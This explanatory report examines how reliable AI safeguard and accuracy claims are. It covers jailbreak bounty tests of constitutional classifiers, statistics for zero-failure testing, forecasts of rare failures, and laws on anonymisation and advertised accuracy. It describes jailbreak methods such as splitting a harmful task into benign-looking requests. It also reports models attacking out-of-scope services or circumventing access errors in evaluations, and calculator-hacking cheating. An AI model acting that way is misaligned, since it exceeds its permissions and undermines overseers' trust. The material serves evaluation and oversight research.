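Anthropic has tested one family of safety filters against both a fixed list of attacks and people who kept trying. The filters learn from examples of allowed and forbidden content, which a language model writes from a list of rules called the "constitution". Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The filters reduced the share that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%, so Anthropic could report that the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts.

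The company also offered money for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to every question on a forbidden list. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early prototype without finding one, but that prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to jailbreak a protected model for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline.

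The public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, though it could normally update them to block a new method.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the second generation of filters. Attackers had found ways to make a question or an answer look harmless on its own, so the new filters evaluate the two together. A detector that needs little compute monitors the model's internal activity and sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter. The false alarm rate in live traffic was 0.05%. In more than 1,700 hours of expert testing, nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model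 would.

An attack can fall short of that standard and still be dangerous, so Cunningham and colleagues also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that get answers to more than five of the eight questions, with a detail score at least half that of an unprotected model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the count for the final system.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | 95% range |
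|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0–3.2 |
| Single filter that sees question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1–3.2 |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3–2.1 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01–2.8 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but one vulnerability is too few to prove that it is the most robust. Even at the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time. The ranges also treat attempts as independent, which they weren't, so the real uncertainty is larger.

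Results also depend on who does the testing. In the paid tests of the two filters in sequence, no single attack produced answers that matched an unprotected model's on every question. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Why an average differs from "no universal attack"

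The 4.4% is the share of prompts from a fixed list that got through, and "no universal attack" describes the best method anyone found, so neither result can be worked out from the other.

Suppose testers try 100 jailbreak methods on each of ten forbidden questions, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. Those 50 successes could come from five methods that each work on all ten questions, or from 50 methods that each work on one. The filter blocks 95% of attempts in both cases. But in the first case, anyone who learns one of the five methods can get answers to all ten questions and share the method online.

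The second case has no universal attack, but if the 50 methods together cover all ten questions, an attacker can still get every answer by collecting ten suitable methods. One method is enough for someone who needs a single answer. A universal attack matters most when the harm requires many steps, as in making a weapon, because the same technique can help with all of them.

### When testers find nothing

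If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer therefore needs about 300,000 tests with no failures. If one test fails, the number needed rises to about 474,000, and if two fail, to about 630,000.

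Three outside organizations tried to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards against hacking before its release. The rule of three gives these limits for the tests in which they found no break:

| Tester | Tests | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | over 6,500 requests | about 1 in 2,200 |
| 10a Labs | over 6,700 prompts | about 1 in 2,200 |
| Gray Swan | 100 harmful questions | 3% |
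| Gray Swan | 24 files of code with a known flaw | 12% |

(Gray Swan also asked 100 questions with both harmful and legitimate uses, and got useful information on two.)

These limits assume that the tests are a random sample of the attacks the model will face, but red-team attempts, in which testers play the attacker, are not. Testers revise their requests after each refusal, so 6,500 requests may amount to far fewer separate attacks. They also concentrate on methods they expect to work, so they should succeed more often than a typical user. But someone with more skill or time might succeed where they failed.

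Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1. In the tests of Constitutional Classifiers, which concerned weapons rather than hacking, people found four attacks that got the model to answer every question despite the first-generation design, and each took an average of 27 hours to find. The only such attack on the single filter that replaced that design took 100 hours to find. A 74-hour test could easily end before anyone found such an attack.

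The number of failures also depends on what counts as a failure. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided that one was permitted use. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that each looked harmless. Four of the ten ended in a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), but in each case a weaker model had supplied a critical part. Anthropic points out that its policy allows the individual requests, and it expects that weaker models could have done about as well on their own. Someone who cares mainly about whether the attacker gets a working exploit might still count all four as failures.

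Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". In the card's own results, Astra had no failures in two tests but did in a third. In the first, Astra worked on very hard hacking exercises and could have cheated by attacking services planted outside the task. It never did, while Sol did in 55.4% of runs. In the second, another model had blocked one of Astra's commands, and Astra never tried to get around the block. But when the obstacle was an ordinary warning, such as an access-denied error, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs.

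### The limit that software engineers met in 1993

Engineers who certify aircraft faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common target for a flight-critical system is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could confirm such a rate.

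They also rejected a shortcut for aircraft that run three programs, each written by a different team for the same job, and follow the majority. The shortcut is to multiply the programs' separate failure rates, which gives a tiny combined rate. But this assumes that the programs fail independently, which engineers can't confirm without the testing they hoped to avoid. The same problem arises when multiplying the failure rates of AI filters used in sequence.

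*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a way to estimate a system's future reliability from a record without failures. Someone who starts with no firm opinion about the failure rate, and then sees the system run for n hours without failing, should put the chance of another m hours without failure at n/(n + m). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. By the same formula, if the filters in Anthropic's public test had gone five days without being broken, they would have had a 71% chance of lasting the final two. Even that estimate was probably too optimistic, because the participants were learning.

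Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can run 300,000 automated tests in parallel, but the grader's accuracy then limits how useful the results are. If the grader wrongly flags one answer in 10,000, it will report about 30 false failures that people will have to check. When the developer changes the model, its instructions or its filters, the earlier results are for a different system.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

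In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict failures that a test of ordinary size would miss. Two prompts may both get refusals when tested, but one may have a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer and the other a 1-in-a-million chance. The researchers estimated this probability, p, for every prompt in a test set, then looked at how the highest p grew as they added prompts.

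They found a regular pattern. Each time the number of prompts rises tenfold, −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by roughly the same factor. In this invented example the factor is 0.75, and a developer who has measured the first two rows can forecast the others:

| Prompts | −ln p for the riskiest prompt | Its chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
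| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 5.4% |

The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest values in each test set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, predicts this pattern under fairly general conditions.

To check the method, the researchers generated up to 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off, though mostly for probabilities that were tiny anyway. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates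 are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

For most of these results, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular sentence of instructions, because they could do that without generating thousands of answers. In a smaller test with complete answers, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

They also found that the combined risk could be high even when each prompt's risk was low. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, about ten will get one. A developer who tested a hundred of them once each would probably see no harmful answers.

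The forecasts assume people will send the same kinds of prompt after release as in the test, but more of them. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies. They extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, while a large service handles billions of requests. The method is therefore better suited to predicting how often ordinary use will go wrong than what a determined attacker will find.

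Sampling thousands of answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation, and Angell and colleagues found a way to reduce it. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change. If the altered model was 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counted as a thousandth of a failure. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers and could measure risks of about 1 in 10,000 with only 500 answers. But it requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

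In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used real conversations instead of test prompts. At OpenAI, they took ChatGPT users' conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. Their forecasts of how often 20 kinds of misbehavior would occur were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For behaviors whose rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

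The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The forecast was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking, a kind of cheating, per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2. On average, the forecasts were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed. The researchers set a detection threshold of about 0.003% for new kinds of misbehavior, so one just below the threshold could happen almost 30,000 times in a billion replies.

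### Equal miss rates, unequal harm

A de-identification score may count a leftover clinic name and a patient's name left beside an HIV diagnosis as one miss each. Safety scores such as Fable 5.1's 94.67% also count minor and dangerous failures equally.

Here are three invented filters, each tested on 10,000 harmful requests. A minor miss does 1 point of harm, a serious one 100, and a catastrophic one 100,000.

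| Filter | Recall | Minor misses | Serious misses | Catastrophic misses | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 495 | 5 | 0 | 995 |
| B | 95% | 440 | 58 | 2 | 206,240 |
| C | 90% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Filters A and B have the same miss rate, but B does about 200 times as much harm. Filter C misses twice as many requests as B but is far safer. The harm totals depend on the points assigned to each miss, which people could reasonably dispute. If a catastrophic miss counted for 1,000 points, B would do only about eight times as much harm as A, though it would still be the worst of the three.

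The average harm per miss, which is 412 points for filter B, is hard to estimate from a sample because harms like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases make up most of the total. A developer who examined 50 of B's 500 misses at random would have an 81% chance of seeing neither catastrophic one, and would then probably estimate an average of about 12. If the sample included one, the estimate would exceed 2,000. No sample of 50 could give a figure near 412. With some heavy-tailed distributions, the sample average never stabilizes, because larger samples keep turning up worse cases.

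An alternative is to estimate how likely failures are at each level of severity. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this in stages in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They score a first batch of answers for severity, keep the prompts that produced the worst ones, generate variations on those prompts and repeat. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, the probability of an answer severe enough to pass the third cutoff is about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The method used as few as 200 answers per model.

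So far they have applied it only to answers that waste computing power by running on too long or repeating themselves. Those problems are easy to score automatically, but the danger of an answer about weapons is not. The prompts were also artificial strings of text, and the researchers caution that the probabilities are not estimates of how often such answers occur in real use.

### Grading a jailbreak

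Developers and critics can disagree about whether a bypass is serious. Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was disputing a claim that someone had jailbroken the model. Labeling a model as jailbroken or not helps little in such a dispute, because a jailbreak may unlock something trivial or disastrous.

When it made Fable 5 available again after redeploying it, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It scores each one on four questions:

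| Part of the score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack it works on |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique |

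The sum determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is informational whatever its other scores would have been. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique exposed a severe flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the problem.

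The first question matters because some successful jailbreaks give attackers little help. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attack methods affected Claude Opus 4's performance on graduate-level science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and to 49% with the other. If a filter misses only attacks that use the first method, attackers get worse help than its miss rate suggests.

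Severity can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming, as the example does, that no other tool could find the flaw then. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain.

Because the four scores are added together, a low score for discoverability pulls down the total for a technique that only a few specialists could discover, even if those specialists work for a hostile government. Reviewers can correct for this by raising the level, but the result then depends on their judgment, and an outsider would need the separate scores to check it. Anthropic has said that it found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That statement doesn't cover how many jailbreaks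 it found at lower levels or how often anyone used them.

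## What current law asks of an accuracy claim

Different laws apply to a hospital that shares notes, a company that sells a chatbot and a vendor that advertises a detector. Some of these laws set out a checklist, some require somebody to judge a risk, some require developers to declare how accurate their systems are, and some require advertisers to have proof of their claims. None of the rules described here treats 95%, or any other single score, as a general pass mark.

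| What the rule demands | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| A completed checklist | HIPAA's Safe Harbor |
| A judgment of risk | HIPAA's Expert Determination, UK and EU tests of anonymisation, UK age checks, laws on frontier AI models |
| A declared metric | The EU's AI Act, US guidance on medical devices |
| Proof of an advertised claim | US federal and state consumer law |

### The expert's "very small" risk

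Safe Harbor is the easiest of these rules to understand and one of the easiest to break, since leaving a single patient's telephone number in a note violates it. If a hospital used a tool with 95% recall and checked nothing by hand, almost two-thirds of its notes containing 20 listed identifiers would violate the rule.

The checklist offers less protection against details that are not on it. A hospital can't use Safe Harbor if it actually knows that the remaining information would identify someone. HHS gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. But a hospital doesn't have "actual knowledge" just because it has read studies of re-identification. So the experiments in which AI agents named interviewees from redacted transcripts wouldn't, by themselves, stop a hospital from using the checklist.

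Under Expert Determination, a hospital can keep details that Safe Harbor bans if an expert finds that the risk of identification is very small. No degree or certificate qualifies someone as an expert. If HHS investigates, it looks at the person's training and their experience de-identifying health data. The hospital must give the expert's written analysis to HHS on request, but doesn't have to publish it or show it to patients.

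HHS describes three things that experts consider about each detail in a record:

- whether it stays the same over time, as a birth date does and a blood glucose level does not
- whether it also appears in a source that gives people's names, and who can get that source
- how far it distinguishes one person from others.

HHS gives the combination of birth year, sex and the first three digits of a ZIP code as an example of low risk. This combination singles out an estimated 0.04% of Americans, which is still more than 130,000 people.

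HHS puts no number on "very small" risk and sets no minimum k for k-anonymity. Its guidance shows how risk varies by place: the voter list was free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so an attacker could more easily match names to records from North Carolina. A fixed limit on how many records may be unique would ignore that difference.

This is a good reason not to set one number for everyone. But without a fixed number, two competent experts can disagree about the same data, and an outsider who learns only that an expert approved a release can't tell what risk the expert accepted. HHS could have kept the flexible standard and still required each expert to publish the risk they estimated and the attacker they assumed.

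The method is better than an average in one respect. HHS says the expert will try to find the record most vulnerable to identification. An expert who did this with the edX data would have looked at the student with the most unusual combination of courses rather than the success rate over half a million students.

The rule does less to address risks that grow after data is released. Some experts put an expiry date on their approval because they expect attackers to gain better tools and data. HHS doesn't require this, and when an approval expires, data the hospital has already shared does not automatically lose its de-identified status. The hospital needs a new assessment only for future releases.

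### The motivated intruder

The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks organisations to consider a particular kind of attacker. The ICO adopted its current guidance on March 28, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office adopted guidance on anonymisation techniques for data protection*. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the guidance has no statutory force, although the ICO takes it into account when judging whether an organisation has complied with the law.

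Under the ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, data is anonymous if the chance of identifying someone is "sufficiently remote". To judge this, an organisation must consider whether a "motivated intruder" would succeed in identifying somebody in the data. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and is willing to question people who know the subject. Examples include a journalist, a stalker, an estranged partner or a researcher trying to prove the anonymisation is weak. For valuable data, such as financial records, the organisation should also consider intruders who have specialist skills or are willing to break the law.

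Several of the attacks described earlier were well within this intruder's means. Sweeney paid $20 for a voter list, and Cohen paid $119.95 for a month of LinkedIn's recruiting service. The ICO lists generative AI chatbots among the obvious resources, so a hospital that tests its notes only against a person with a search engine is assuming too weak an intruder.

The test has no pass mark either. The ICO does not count even a correct educated guess as a disclosure, because the intruder needs "a degree of certainty", but it doesn't say how much. Krčo and colleagues counted a person as re-identified when a guess had better than a one-in-five chance of being right. An organisation that required 90% certainty could run the same attack and report far fewer people at risk.

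Organisations may carry out the test themselves, although the ICO points out that an outside tester may know of data and techniques that staff have overlooked. Organisations must record their reasoning and keep it under review. In one of the ICO's examples, a public authority releases the same kind of statistics about a programme for three years. It withholds them in the fourth, though they are no more detailed, because participants have become easier to identify now that the programme is smaller and the press has begun to write about them.

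The guidance itself may change. The ICO put it under review after Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025.

### Anonymous to whom?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data about anyone who can be identified by means "reasonably likely to be used". In September 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on whether identifiability depends on who holds the data.

The case began with the collapse of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, objected that the SRB hadn't told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte might receive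 their comments.

The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person". A comment might be anonymous in Deloitte's hands if Deloitte had no realistic way to find out who wrote it. The SRB still had to tell people where their comments would go, because it knew who they were when it collected them.

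After this ruling, an organisation that calls a dataset anonymous has to be clear about who it is anonymous to. Morris and colleagues' matching model, for example, identified patients from redacted notes using the hospital's own database. The same notes might be anonymous to a research institute that has no such database and could not get one.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied the ruling in draft guidelines in July 2026. Inside Privacy (2026) reports that the public could comment on them until October 30. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the likelihood of identification need not be zero but must be "insignificant". Data is safely anonymous if it passes three tests:

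| Test | What must not be possible | An earlier case that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| No record isolation | Finding a combination of details that belongs to one person only | The edX students with unique course lists |
| No linkage | Matching a person's record to information about them elsewhere | Governor Weld and the Cambridge voter list |
| No inference | Learning something specific about a person that depends on their data | Anna, whose three possible records all listed HIV |

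Data that fails a test may still be anonymous, but the organisation then has to analyse whether the failure could lead to someone being identified. The inference test covers the weakness in k-anonymity that exposed Anna. In a similar example from the EDPB, a manager receives only the totals from an anonymous staff survey. If everyone on the team answered and nobody gave a score above 3, the manager knows that each of them is critical of the company. The test also covers the attack by Sarkar and colleagues, in which someone works out that a patient's note was in a training set.

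The guidelines also count a whole dataset as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If that is true for only 95% of the people and the organisation can't separate their records from the rest, it has to treat the whole dataset as personal data. An attack method can count as successful even if it works on only one person.

The EDPB makes an exception for an attacker who infers one employee's salary correctly but can't tell which of many guesses is right. It doesn't consider that attack effective. This favors hospitals that hide missed names among realistic fakes. But in the parrot attack on such notes, 211 of the 402 suspected leaks were real. The draft doesn't settle whether a 52% chance of being right is enough to treat someone differently.

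Judging when a risk is insignificant for everyone is also difficult, because a risk that is small for each person can be large across a dataset. In the test that HHS commissioned on Safe Harbor data, researchers re-identified 0.013% of about 15,000 patients. If each patient had that risk, most people would call it insignificant, but the chance of identifying at least one patient in a dataset of that size would be about 86%. The EDPB asks about the likelihood for each individual, while the ICO suggests that organisations with large datasets consider the risk to "at least one or a few" people, so an organisation could pass the EDPB's version of the test and fail the ICO's.

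On three other points, the EDPB is stricter than many organisations would like:

- It warns against assuming that nobody has a motive to identify people, because motives change and identification can happen by accident.
- It doesn't treat a contract that forbids re-identification as equal to a legal ban. Contracts can only add to technical protection. El Emam and colleagues had recommended such contracts, and HHS lets an expert take them into account.
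- It expects AI agents to lower the time and cost of attacks, and recommends a margin of safety and periodic reassessment.

Under the draft, organisations also should not call their data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if individuals are still identifiable. A truthful statement that a tool removed 95% of identifiers would not make either word acceptable.

EU lawmakers may still change the definition of personal data that these rules depend on. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, described in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The Commission wanted the GDPR to say that information is not necessarily personal for one organisation just because another could identify the individual. In a joint opinion adopted in February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS expressed "marked unease" about the new definition, according to the National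 Law Review. In October the member states agreed to keep the existing one, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They can't begin final negotiations until the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

### Declaring accuracy under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the headline accuracy figure. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate to an "appropriate" level, and their providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs on the particular groups of people it is meant for.

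These articles would help with some of the problems described earlier. If Privacy Filter counted as high-risk, a known weakness such as its low recall on addresses would belong in the instructions. So would a known performance gap between Asian and white names in a tool such as NeuroNER, if the provider or a regulator considered that information appropriate.

But the Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't choose the metric. In the example of the 1,000-word note, the redaction tool's provider could declare 98.6% and name "accuracy" as the metric. The provider must explain in its technical documentation why the metric suits the system, but that documentation is for regulators, and the customer gets only the instructions.

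The Act leaves the details to technical standards and to benchmarks that the Commission is supposed to encourage. These could specify which errors to count, how to choose the test data, how large a test must be and how to express uncertainty. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers, so the law's practical effect depends largely on what the standards contain.

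Late standards were one of the main reasons for postponing the duties. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved the duties to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on August 2, 2028. Until those dates, providers have no duty under the Act to declare their systems' accuracy.

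Even after those dates, Articles 13 and 15 will not apply to most of the percentages in the earlier sections. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because people ask it dangerous questions, and software that removes names from documents would usually not be on the list either.

### Safeguards on the most powerful models

Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models face separate rules. In the EU, they can show they meet the AI Act's safety duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it.

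The code's safety chapter calls for more than a refusal rate. Safeguards must be robust under "adversarial pressure", such as attempts to jailbreak a model or to remove its refusals by further training. Developers are expected to test how well each safeguard works, whether people can get around it and how its effectiveness could change. They report the results to the EU's AI Office, along with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These examples would help an official understand what the developer counted as a harmful answer, but five are far too few to estimate an error rate.

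A claim of "95% of harmful requests refused" would not meet these demands on its own, because it doesn't show what happens when someone keeps trying. But under the code, developers decide what level of risk is acceptable. They also have to publish only a summary of their reports, and only when publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, so the AI Office may see evidence that customers never see.

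California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, how they decide whether their safeguards are adequate and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

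The law's requirements do not include a success rate or a method of testing. It also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most of the areas covered by Fable 5.1's harmless response rate of 94.67%, such as disordered eating and illegal drugs, have little to do with that kind of incident.

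New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. An evaluator could then have checked an accuracy percentage by rerunning the prompts and regrading the answers. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes that bring it closer to California's law.

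### Medical devices and age checks

Medical device regulators have more experience with accuracy percentages. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that makers of AI-enabled devices report performance with confidence intervals and break it down by subgroups such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. It also asks them to consider differences between hospitals and types of equipment. The recommendations are not binding, but a company that ignores them may have trouble getting its device approved.

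Confidence intervals matter most for small groups. These are standard 95% intervals for a device that catches 95% of cases in each test:

| Cases caught | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 950 of 1,000 | 95% | 93.5–96.2% |
| 95 of 100 | 95% | 89–98% |
| 19 of 20 | 95% | 76–99% |

A company could test its device on 1,000 patients, only 20 of them from a minority group, and report 95% both overall and for that group. If the company also gives confidence intervals, a reader can see that the device might miss almost a quarter of the cases in the group. Reporting subgroup results without intervals could create false confidence, and giving only one interval for all 1,000 patients would hide the problem.

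In guidance from 2007, the FDA tells makers of diagnostic tests to report results for positive and negative cases separately, since overall agreement doesn't distinguish between them. Separate results would have shown that the tool with 96% accuracy removed nothing.

The guidance also warns against rechecking only the cases where the new test disagrees with the answer key, then correcting the key and publishing a better score. Rechecking these cases can turn disagreements into agreements but can't find cases where the test and the key are both wrong, so the score can only stay the same or rise. The FDA's advice doesn't apply to redaction software, but OpenAI's correction of the Privacy Filter benchmark had a similar weakness.

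Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, faced the question of a numerical threshold directly. Under the Online Safety Act, services that allow pornography must use "highly effective" checks to keep children out. Ofcom's guidance from January 2025 has four criteria:

| Criterion | What the service has to consider |
|---|---|
| Technical accuracy | Whether the method gets people's ages right in a laboratory test |
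| Robustness | Whether it still works in real conditions, including when children try to fool it |
| Reliability | Whether it gives consistent results and relies on trustworthy evidence |
| Fairness | Whether it works less well for some groups of people |

Ofcom decided not to set a minimum accuracy for age checks because it thought the evidence was not yet good enough to support one. It left open the possibility of setting one later.

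With a threshold, services would know what to aim for, parents could compare them, and Ofcom could prove a breach more easily. But a company could meet a threshold of 95% by testing its method mostly on people in their forties, whom software rarely mistakes for children. To prevent that, Ofcom would also have to specify the ages, lighting, cameras and attempts to trick the software that the test must include. The difficulty of reaching 95% would then depend mostly on those rules, and only people who knew them could interpret the figure.

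A good laboratory score is also not enough to meet the four criteria. A face scanner that judges 95% of test photographs correctly would fail on robustness if a child could get past it by holding up a picture of an adult. Robustness, Ofcom's second criterion, resembles the EU code's requirement that AI safeguards withstand attack.

### Texas and the hallucination rate

Consumer law works differently, because it applies only when a company has made a claim. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' records, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below one per 100,000, which is the same number. A hallucination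 is a false or misleading statement that an AI model has made up.

The Texas attorney general investigated and alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied this. The two sides settled in September 2024 without a fine or any admission of wrongdoing, and Pieces later complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the settlement.

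Texas did not announce a corrected rate, so the case doesn't establish how often the software was wrong. By the rule of three, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support its claim. If a clinician needed five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Software could check the summaries faster, but it would have to miss almost no hallucinations.

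What the claim means also depends on what the company counted. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was per summary, the claim could have been true even if up to 54 of them contained a severe hallucination. If it was per sentence, and each summary had 20 sentences, there could have been up to 1,080 severe hallucinations. Pieces could also have lowered the rate by classing more hallucinations as mild, without improving the software.

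The settlement addresses these gaps. As the law firm Manatt explains in *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, Pieces must disclose in its advertising how it defines and calculates each metric. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company can instead have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. Pieces must also tell customers about known risks and limitations, and give them what they need to watch for patterns of inaccuracy. The terms last for five years, and Texas courts would treat a breach as initial evidence that Pieces had broken the state's consumer law.

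These are among the most useful disclosure terms in this section, but they bind only one company. For a competitor running the same advertisement, they are only a warning of what Texas might do.

### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI model had written a text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal law against deceptive advertising, took up the case in April 2025. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company claimed that its tool was more than 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. In testing on non-academic text, the tool was about 53% accurate.

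The 98% figure may have been accurate for some test on academic text, but applying it to all other text was deceptive. Hospitals face the same problem when a redaction tool that did well on one department's notes does worse on another's.

The FTC's own 53% figure is also ambiguous. Its announcement describes the figure as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content, which sounds like a mixture of human and AI writing. If half of the texts were human, the tool did little better than guessing at random. But the FTC's legal analysis refers to "non-academic AI-generated text". On that reading, the 53% is recall, the share of AI-written texts that the tool caught, and a tool that labelled every text as AI-written would have scored 100%. Neither description includes how often the tool mislabelled human writing as AI-written, the error that would most harm a freelancer or a student.

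The FTC's commissioners approved the final order 3–0, on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may make claims about how well its AI detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable" evidence for them at the time. It must keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. Within a day of making such a claim, it must also post a description of the evidence on its website. Most of the order lasts 20 years, and it doesn't include a fine.

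The FTC referred to the quality, quantity and timeliness of evidence but didn't define what would be enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) predicts that companies will need information about both how a model was trained and how it was tested. Workado's case supports that reading, since a test on the wrong kind of text didn't count as proof.

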